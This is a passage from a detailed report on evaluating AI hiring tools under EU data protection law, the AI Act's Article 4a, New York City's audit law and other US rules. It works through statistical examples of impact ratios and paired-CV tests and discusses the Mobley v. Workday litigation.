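Minimisation applies to the number of records as well as to the fields. If a tool gives a yes or no for each applicant, the margin of error on its accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of applicants in a random sample. In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of five percentage points takes 385 records and a margin of two points takes 2,401. An employer that only needs to know whether a tool is right about 70% or 85% of the time would struggle to justify using 50,000 CVs. Ranking tests need more, because each vacancy comes with its whole pool of candidates, and 1,000 applicants for one job say little about performance on other jobs.

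Retention limits are a common obstacle because many employers delete rejected applications after some months, once the time for discrimination claims has passed. They cannot keep every application just in case a test might be useful one day. An employer that plans a test should choose the sample while it still lawfully holds the records, and set a date for deleting the sample. The AI Act's ten-year rule for technical files does not justify keeping the CVs that long, since the file must describe the test data but need not include it.

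The controller must also tell people about the test. If it collected the data directly from them, Article 13 requires it to do so before using the data for the new purpose, and the only exception is for people who already have the information. The exception for disproportionate effort is in Article 14 and applies to data from other sources, such as a recruitment agency. An employer that wants to test on next year's applications would save itself trouble by adding a sentence about the test to its privacy notice now.

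Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, if processing is likely to put people at high risk. Guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018 list nine warning signs, and processing that shows two of them usually needs an assessment. The signs include scoring people, using new technology, and processing data about vulnerable people, a group that includes workers because they depend on their employer. Most model tests on real employment data will therefore need an assessment, even if no manager sees the scores.

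### When benchmark work counts as research

The GDPR has looser rules for scientific research. It presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the controller first collected the data, so the Article 6(4) compatibility test does not apply. Researchers can store data for longer and can refuse an erasure request that would seriously impair the research. The EDPB also gives research significant weight when balancing legitimate interests. But Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if it is good enough, otherwise pseudonymised data, and directly identifying data only if strictly necessary.

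A company's project can qualify as research even if the company hopes to profit from the results. The EDPB proposes six factors for distinguishing research from other work. If a project meets all six, the EDPB presumes it is research; otherwise the controller has to justify calling it research. The table applies the factors to two projects that might use the same CVs and models.

| Factor | Choosing a vendor in-house | Joint study with a university |
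|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Possible, with a written plan | Research plan with hypotheses |
| Ethical standards | Usually no ethics review | Independent board reviews the plan |
| Verifiable, shared results | Scores stay with the purchasing team | Published method and results |
| Independence | Staff answer to the buyer | Qualified researchers choose the methods and can publish |
| Aim | Buying a suitable product | General knowledge, perhaps also a product |
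| New knowledge | Unlikely | Possible, for instance on whether public scores predict private ones |

The university study resembles an EDPB example in which an AI start-up and a university faculty investigate bias in generative models, with ethics review and a peer-reviewed paper. The in-house comparison is closer to the EDPB's example of a retailer that analyses customers for its marketing strategy, which does not qualify as research. The research rules therefore probably do not apply to most companies testing a tool for their own use.

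A study can still qualify as research if the records stay private, because the EDPB accepts limits on access to protect trade secrets. A contract that lets the company block unfavourable results would be a bigger problem, since researchers should be free to publish. The ethics review and the research plan should also come before anyone opens the CVs, so calling a finished vendor comparison "research" and posting the scores online would not be enough.

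The company can use a genuine study's overall findings to choose a product, since research may also serve commercial interests. But it needs a new compatibility test if it wants to reuse the personal records for the purchase.

CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, raises concerns about the six factors and points out that the GDPR's own description of research includes technological development and privately funded work. But even under a broad definition, a procurement test that no one outside the company will ever see would be hard to count as research.

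### A test set of past applications, field by field

Suppose the supermarket chain wants to compare three tools for ranking applicants for store-manager jobs. It has 1,200 applications for 20 vacancies from the past six months, and the tools run on its own servers. The three tools scored almost the same on invented CVs, but one did much worse on short CVs in a small real sample. The chain relies on legitimate interests and has completed an impact assessment. Its privacy notice did not mention testing, so it emails the applicants before it starts and removes anyone who objects.

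Two recruiters who had no part in the original decisions will judge whether each person meets the stated requirements. The chain checks whether the tools or the recruiters need each field for that judgement.

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, photo, email, telephone | Remove | Irrelevant to the requirements |
| Application number | Replace with a test code | A separate key lets the chain handle objections; it destroys the key after the test |
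| Home address | Remove | The requirements do not mention distance |
| Date of birth | Remove | Age is not a requirement |
| Job titles, duties, licences, languages | Keep | The tools have to assess these |
| Employment dates | Shift all dates in a CV by the same random number of months | Preserves the length of each job and any gaps |
| Names of past employers | Keep large firms; describe small ones by sector and size | A manager at a village shop is easy to identify |
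| Education | Keep level and subject; remove school and year | The year gives away age |
| Cover letter | Leave out | The tools can rank without it, and people mention illness and family in it |
| Salary expectation | Remove | Irrelevant to the requirements |
| Health details, union membership | Remove | Special category data need a further legal exception |
| Recruiters' notes | Leave out | Opinions about a person that could also sway the new assessors |
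| Whether a recruiter opened the CV, invited or hired the person | Keep in a separate file | Useful for comparison with the new labels, but not an input |

The resulting set is still personal data, because someone who knows an applicant could recognise the career history. Access therefore stays limited to the test team, and the chain deletes the set on the date in its plan. Testing for discrimination would need other data, such as sex or ethnic origin, and a separate justification.

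The edits also change the test, because a tool that normally recognises small local employers will get only "food shop, under ten staff" and may score lower than it would in daily use. The chain gives all three tools the same edited CVs and notes the edits beside the scores. If it suspects that employer names matter a lot, it can add a further test to the plan, then restore the names for one or two vacancies and see whether the tools' ranking changes.

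Suppose one vendor then asks for salary expectations because its product normally uses them. Before sending anything, the chain should decide whether the comparison needs them, and amend the plan if it does. The Workday company got into trouble by sending data that wasn't on its own list. Salary expectations aren't needed to judge who meets the requirements of a store-manager job, so the vendor's tool has to work without them.

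## Testing for discrimination when sensitive data are restricted

To check whether a hiring tool treats groups equally, an evaluator needs to know what the tool decided about each applicant and which group the applicant belongs to. Application files often don't record the group, and EU law restricts the use of some of this information, including ethnicity and disability. The supermarket chain removed dates of birth and health details from its test set because the tools did not need them, so it cannot tell whether the tools disadvantage older or disabled applicants.

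### The impact ratio in small groups

The usual starting point is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool advances 72 of 240 applicants from one ethnic group and 9 of 40 from another:

impact ratio = (9 / 40) ÷ (72 / 240) = 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75

Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If the tool had advanced one more person from the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.83, above that threshold.

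A confidence interval shows how little 40 people can prove. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

SE = √(1/9 − 1/40 + 1/72 − 1/240) ≈ 0.31

and dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × SE) gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.4. The tool might select the smaller group at less than half the rate of the larger one, or it might favour the smaller group. Even a tool that advanced 30% of both groups in the long run would pick nine or fewer out of 40 about one time in five. At the same selection rates, the smaller group would need about 180 applicants and the larger about 1,070 before the interval excluded 1. For the whole interval to fall below 0.8, the smaller group would need about 3,500. A ratio of 0.83 in a group of 40 is equally poor evidence that the tool is fair.

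Very small groups can also distort the comparison for everyone else. If a third group has five applicants and the tool advances two, its rate of 40% becomes the reference and the largest group's ratio drops from 1 to 0.75. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum group size before seeing the results. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) recommends minimum counts and reliability estimates for a monitoring system designed with the job platform InfoJobs. The paper's platform data averaged about 210 applications per job offer, so a group making up 5% of applicants would have averaged ten or eleven people per offer.

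Combining vacancies gives larger groups but can create a gap that no single vacancy has. Suppose a tool advances half of all warehouse applicants and a tenth of all office applicants, regardless of group. If 150 of the 200 people in one group apply to the warehouse but only 10 of the 40 in the other do, the combined rates are 40% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.5. Combining can also hide a disadvantage in several small departments when a large one has no gap, as He and colleagues point out. Evaluators should report both the combined figure and the figures by type of job.

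A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage. A court can find discrimination even when the ratio looks acceptable.

### Which characteristics are special category data

EU employment law prohibits discrimination based on sex, age, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. All of these except sex and age are special categories of personal data under the GDPR, with disability usually counting as health data.

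The chain can therefore test for sex and age discrimination under the ordinary GDPR rules. It could record each person's sex and a broad age band in a separate file under the same test codes, so that the tools never receive this information.

The boundary is less clear for data that only suggest a special category. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the strict rules also cover information that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. A surname can similarly suggest ethnic origin. An evaluator who sorts applicants by the ethnicity their names suggest is probably processing special category data, though it would be impractical to treat every list of names that way.

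Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but employers can rarely rely on it with applicants. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that no EU-level exception existed for detecting bias. Article 4a of the AI Act now provides one.

### What Article 4a allows

The exception was originally in Article 10(5) of the AI Act and covered only providers of high-risk systems. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and the AI Act, cites it as an example of the Act giving providers rights as well as burdens. Providers never got to use Article 10(5), because the Digital Omnibus deleted it on 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to apply, and moved its conditions to Article 4a.

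The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Union's stated reason for the extension is that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. The newly covered providers and deployers may process special category data only to look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Testing hiring tools for discrimination fits easily within that limit, though the extension does not require it.

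The European Commission proposed allowing this processing where "necessary". The Council and the Parliament both raised the standard to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European data protection authorities had recommended the stricter standard in January, the National Law Review (2026) reported.

Article 4a already applies, although the duties for employment tools start only in December 2027. According to a recital, the article should apply from the AI Act's date of application so that providers can prepare. That suggests 2 August 2026, but Article 4a belongs to a chapter that was already in force, so it may have applied from 27 July, which matters only for tests run between those dates.

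A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- **(a) No other data would work.** The company could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- **(b) Technical protection.** It limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. The chain could keep ethnicity in a separate encrypted file and let the test software output only group totals.
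- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can open the data, and the company documents their access. Recruiters should not be among them.
- **(d) No other parties.** The company doesn't pass the data on or let anyone else see them.
- **(e) Deletion.** It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- **(f) Written reasons.** Its records of processing explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

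Condition (e) complicates repeated testing. A company needs the data to check that a correction worked, but once it has confirmed this, it must delete them and will have no labels for testing the next version. If the test finds no bias, the company must delete the data when the retention period ends.

Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, so even if the chain met the six conditions, it would still have to follow the ordinary rules for testing on real applications. The European Union connects Article 4a to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest.

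It is unclear whether a provider may use Article 4a after selling its system. He and colleagues read Article 10(5) as covering only tests before sale, because it concerned the quality of training, validation and testing data. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the tension between discrimination and data protection law, quotes the 2021 draft, which also mentioned monitoring. The final version does not, which supports their reading. Article 4a still refers providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, to the rules on data quality. The chain can therefore probably check how a tool it already uses treats applicants, but the tool's vendor may have a narrower permission.

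### The ban on sharing

Condition (d) requires that the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". This condition was not in the 2021 draft, and it has the greatest effect on shared evaluations.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) interprets the AI Act strictly. It gives the example of a European team that is building a recruitment system and shares special category data with overseas researchers who specialise in unbiased AI. The paper concludes that this would breach the AI Act, although the GDPR has ways to allow such sharing.

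Good arguments also support a looser reading, which would let the company use a processor. The GDPR does not count a processor as a "third party", and condition (c) already expects authorised people to have access. The AI Act also gives regulators access to test data, so "other parties" cannot include everyone. But the legislators wrote "other parties" instead of using the GDPR's term, and they kept that wording in 2026, when they could have added an exception for processors. The looser reading seems defensible for a processor that only follows instructions, but hard to extend to anyone who uses the data for their own purposes.

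| Situation | Strict reading | Looser reading | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host or other processor | Prohibited | Allowed on the company's instructions | Keep the group data on the company's own servers |
| Outside auditor | Prohibited | Allowed if the auditor acts as a processor | The auditor writes the test and sees only group totals |
| Joint benchmark with other employers | Prohibited | Prohibited, as each has its own purposes | Each employer runs the same test and shares group totals |
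| Published test set | Prohibited | Prohibited | Publish invented CVs |

Even under the looser reading, an auditor who decides what to examine and how is probably a separate controller, and therefore another party. Following the company's instructions can make the auditor a processor, but it also makes the auditor less independent and so less credible.

The ban can also keep vendors from getting the data they need to test for bias. From December 2027, the vendor of a ranking tool must do this testing, but the chain is more likely to know its applicants' ethnicity. If the chain relies on Article 4a, it cannot give the vendor that information, even in coded form. Instead, the vendor can send the chain a script that calculates selection rates by group, and the chain can return the totals if the groups are large enough that they don't reveal information about individuals.

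Condition (d) limits only processing that relies on Article 4a. A research institute that obtains valid explicit consent from volunteers can share their data as far as the consent and the GDPR allow. Secure joint computation also lets outsiders help calculate group results without seeing anyone's data. *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that joint guidelines from the European Commission and the EDPB would cover bias detection, but the guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December.

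The United Kingdom has a simpler rule. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation when this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and they must stop processing a person's data for this purpose if that person objects in writing. The rule is not specific to AI and has no equivalent of condition (d), so a British employer can give an outside auditor access under the ordinary data protection rules.

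### Paired CVs

Condition (a) means that an evaluator must consider substitutes before using real special category data. The most common substitute is paired CVs. The evaluator makes two versions of a CV that differ only in one signal, usually a name, gives both to the tool, and repeats this with many CVs, names and vacancies. Nobody has to reveal their ethnicity, because the evaluator assigns it.

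The method needs fewer people than an impact ratio because it compares each CV with itself under a different name. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 40 in which only the first name advances and 15 in which only the second does. The tool treats both names the same in the other 945 pairs. The gap is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 4 points if the pairs are independent. Testing ten name changes on each of 100 CVs would also produce 1,000 pairs, but the evidence would be weaker because pairs from the same CV may not be independent.

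In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked each model to choose the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across about 30,000 choices in 70 professions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. They also chose whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time, so a test that always put the women first would have greatly exaggerated the gap. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible. A company should therefore test a tool on the task it uses the tool for, whether that is comparing CVs or rating them one at a time.

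Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that details about the employer also affect bias. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open ones. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which earlier studies had suggested were enough, failed when Karvonen and Marks added a company name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college they had attended, so removing names was not a complete remedy.

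The direction of bias also varies. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) that models which match CVs to job descriptions by textual similarity favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests. Vendors have since replaced many of the models in all three studies. An employer can copy the methods, but it needs to test its own tool.

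Paired CVs show whether a tool reacts to a signal, but not whether its other criteria put a group at a disadvantage. A tool that marks down career gaps will treat both versions of a CV the same and pass, even if it rejects many people who took time off because of illness or to care for children. EU law calls this indirect discrimination. Names are also imprecise signals, since they can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity. They reveal almost nothing about disability, so an evaluator would have to add another signal, such as a role in a disabled students' society.

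### Estimates, surveys and synthetic records

To measure indirect discrimination, an evaluator needs information about the groups of real applicants, or at least an estimate. One method combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that 2% of group B and 1% of group A live in the applicant's area. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.012 for group B and 0.004 for group A, so the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.012 / 0.016, or 75%. The method assumes that surname and area are independent within each group. It also needs population statistics on ethnicity, which countries such as France and Germany do not collect in their censuses.

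Errors in estimating ethnicity usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, but 12 of the 40 people the method places in the smaller group belong to the larger one, and 12 people from the smaller group are placed in the larger one. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the evaluator can expect to measure rates of about 29.6% and 24.8%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, which would remove the warning. Estimating ethnicity also doesn't avoid the legal problem, because the estimates are probably special category data, and they are inaccurate.

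Instead of guessing each person's group, an evaluator can calculate upper and lower limits on a group's selection rate. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) deals with cases where the decisions and the group data are held separately. Suppose a tool advances 50 of the 100 applicants from a district, and separate statistics show that 90 of the 100 belong to group B. At most ten of those who advanced can be from other groups, so between 40 and 50 belong to group B, and its selection rate is between 44% and 56%. If only half the applicants belonged to group B, its rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The limits are most useful where groups live or work largely apart.

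A voluntary survey provides better labels, but only for those who answer. He and colleagues propose that an independent body run the survey and ask for consent after applicants know the result. The employer should not find out who answered. These steps make it easier to refuse and make valid consent more likely, but respondents may still not be typical of all applicants. Suppose the smaller group has 100 applicants, of whom only 40 answer, and the tool advanced 9 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. The group's true rate is 27%, and if the larger group's rate is still 30%, the true ratio is 0.90 instead of the 0.75 calculated from respondents. The employer could not detect this error because it would not know which group the nonrespondents belong to. Statistical corrections can help, but they depend on assumptions about why people did not answer.

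Synthetic records can supply large, balanced groups and are easy to share, but they are limited as a test for discrimination. The generator needs real data on the groups to reproduce how career gaps or foreign qualifications vary between them. If the evaluator makes up these differences, the test only shows how the tool would behave if they were real.

It makes sense for the supermarket chain to start with paired CVs, because they are cheap and need no sensitive data. If the tools ignore names but a survey still suggests a low ratio for one ethnic group, the chain should look at the criteria. It could add an invented career gap to half of a set of otherwise identical CVs and see how far they fall in the ranking. If they fall many places, the chain can raise a specific fault with the vendor. If the chain still cannot explain the low ratio, it has a documented reason to use Article 4a.

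## What US rules require employers to test, keep and publish

New York City requires employers that screen applicants with certain AI tools to have an outside auditor compare the results by race and sex, and to publish the comparison. The applications themselves stay private. A strict reading of Article 4a would prohibit such an audit in the EU. No US federal law imposes a similar duty, so what an employer must test, keep or publish depends largely on where it hires.

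### Tools that New York City covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law covers both hiring and promotion, from the first screening to the final decision. It applies to jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time, to remote jobs attached to one, and to employment agencies based in the city.

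The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations. The employer

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
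- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

New York's law does not apply if a recruiter gives the tool's score a weight of 30% and their own reading of the CV 40%. The European Commission would probably still treat the same tool as high-risk, because it appreciably influences who gets the job. New York's law also excludes tools that search a CV database before anyone has applied, but the Commission's draft includes them.

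### Who audits and what they calculate

An auditor is not independent if they helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from selection rates. For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the city's example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 50 (54.3%) score above the median, and of the 76 women, 34 (44.7%) do. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.82 for women. The auditor repeats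 the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of sex and race, which makes 23 ratios in all.

Counting how many people score above the median can fail to reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, and the audit doesn't show this.

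The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply. It does not require tests for bias by age or disability. It also does not require any measure of accuracy, so a tool that scored people at random would tend to do well on the required tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

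### Pooled data, test data and missing groups

Auditors must normally use historical data, which comes from real use of the tool on applicants or staff. They may pool data from several employers, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs, so an audit could use data almost entirely from other companies' applicants. Pooling can also hide differences between jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

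An auditor may use test data, which can be invented, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined that term. The published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and where the test data came from.

The city does not let auditors guess anyone's race or sex, so they can't use the surname method. They leave people whose race or sex is unknown out of the ratios and report how many there were. Leaving them out can change the result a lot. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. That assumption is extreme, but nothing in the audit rules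 it out.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is an odd way to deal with unreliable small samples. In a sample of 10,000 people, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 199, but in the "culture fit" example the auditor must include the ratio for a group of four because it makes up just over 2%.

### What the public can see

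Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, or link to one. The summary contains

- the date of the audit and the date the employer started using the tool;
- the source of the data and an explanation of them;
- the number of people whose race or sex is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for every group.

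It must stay online until at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications it will assess. Applicants can ask what type of data the employer collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

The employer does not have to publish applications, individual scores, code or the full audit report. Publishing results for small groups is still a privacy risk. The city's "culture fit" table shows that three of the four men in the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group scored above the median. Leaving out a small group's ratio doesn't reduce this risk, because the employer must still publish the group's size and rate.

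New York's public summaries give a tool's results for each group but need not include its accuracy. The EU database under the AI Act will include a tool's declared accuracy, but not necessarily its results by group.

### Few audits and little enforcement

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching. These were in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI.

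The low number does not show how many employers break the law, because an outsider cannot tell why an employer has no published audit, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The employer may be violating the law, may not use AI, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have stopped using such tools, as some New York employers did according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), the researcher Jacob Metcalf says employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. Providers under the AI Act have similar freedom, but they must document any exception they claim.

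*Null Compliance* reports that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one that did. An employer can therefore truthfully describe nearly all its ratios as acceptable even when one group does badly. A low ratio in a tiny group may also be due to chance.

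Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for most. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

The researchers also found that 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and others had used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so their results are not evidence about the tool. Several employers' reports on products from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses, which the pooling rules may allow. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some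 employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying. Applicants who got no notice may also not know that a tool was used.

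The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but would not commit to looking for violations beyond complaints or to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had identified. Both work for DCI, a firm that carries out the audits the law requires. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has a new commissioner, more money and a data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

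### California, Colorado and Illinois

California does not require employers to publish audits. Its Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, extended them to automated decision systems on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, including a tool's inputs and outputs and any data used to customise it for that employer. In Europe, the GDPR requires employers to delete applications once they no longer need them, so a company that uses one tool to hire in both places needs two deletion schedules.

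The California rules don't require a bias test either, but they make testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence against one. A court can consider whether the employer tested, how good, recent and broad the test was, the results, and how the employer responded to them. An employer that ignored a bad result could find it harder to defend a claim.

Since 2023, California's privacy law has covered staff and applicants at businesses that are large enough or handle enough personal data. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require a business to write a risk assessment before it uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. Assessments for existing uses are due by the end of 2027. The state can demand the assessment, but the business need not publish it. Rules on technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decisions are due to apply from 1 January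 2027. They give people a right to notice, an explanation and, in some cases, an opt-out. A business need not offer the opt-out for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, both of which would be difficult to show without a test.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It required employers using high-risk systems to assess the risk of discrimination every year and to keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using the system. The attorney general could demand to see the assessments, and handing them over would not waive legal privilege. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. Many guides still describe the 2024 text, so an employer should check the version in force before planning tests around it.

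Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a substitute for those groups. Employers must tell people that they use AI for these decisions, but they do not have to audit it.

An older Illinois law does require some employers to report results. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who get one, those who don't and those it hires. A state department checks these reports for signs of racial bias. The state can therefore compare employers without requiring them to publish their figures.

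### What remains of federal guidance

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It also prohibits practices that have a disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, unless the employer can justify them as job-related and necessary. The 0.8 threshold comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which also tell employers to keep records of how their selection methods affect different groups.

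In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published guidance on applying these principles to algorithms. It took the guidance down in January 2025, after the change of president. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC later moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that such enforcement contradicts Title VII.

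The disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 is still law, and applicants can sue under it without the government's support. State agencies can also enforce their own laws. For employers, the main change is that a federal investigation based only on unequal results has become less likely.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private lawsuit concerns Workday, whose HR system the German dental firm was testing. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November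 2026 to break up that group. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Before trial in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. Mobley and the other plaintiffs asked for Workday's private bias tests, among other things. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on these requests on 29 May 2026, and *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains her decisions.

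| Material | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-testing data | Workday can withhold them | Its lawyers selected the data in order to give legal advice |
| Customers' applicant records | Workday need not produce them | The plaintiffs did not show that it could obtain them from customers on demand |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Workday must produce them | It uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports bear on what it knew |
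| Applicants' names | No ruling needed | The plaintiffs had accepted that they did not need names |

Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, allowed Workday to withhold the tests. The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is not legal advice. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a Houston Harbaugh newsletter for defence lawyers, explains why these arguments failed. Workday claimed privilege over its lawyers' choices of what to test and how, because these could reveal their legal thinking, but not over raw applicant data. Merely having a lawyer order the tests would not have been enough. Workday had also restricted access to the tests and never submitted the results to a regulator.

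Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet and shown data from one test to an outside auditor. The plaintiffs argued that it had given up privilege by doing so, but the judge disagreed, and District Judge Rita Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June. Other courts do not have to follow it, and a company with looser procedures could lose the same argument.

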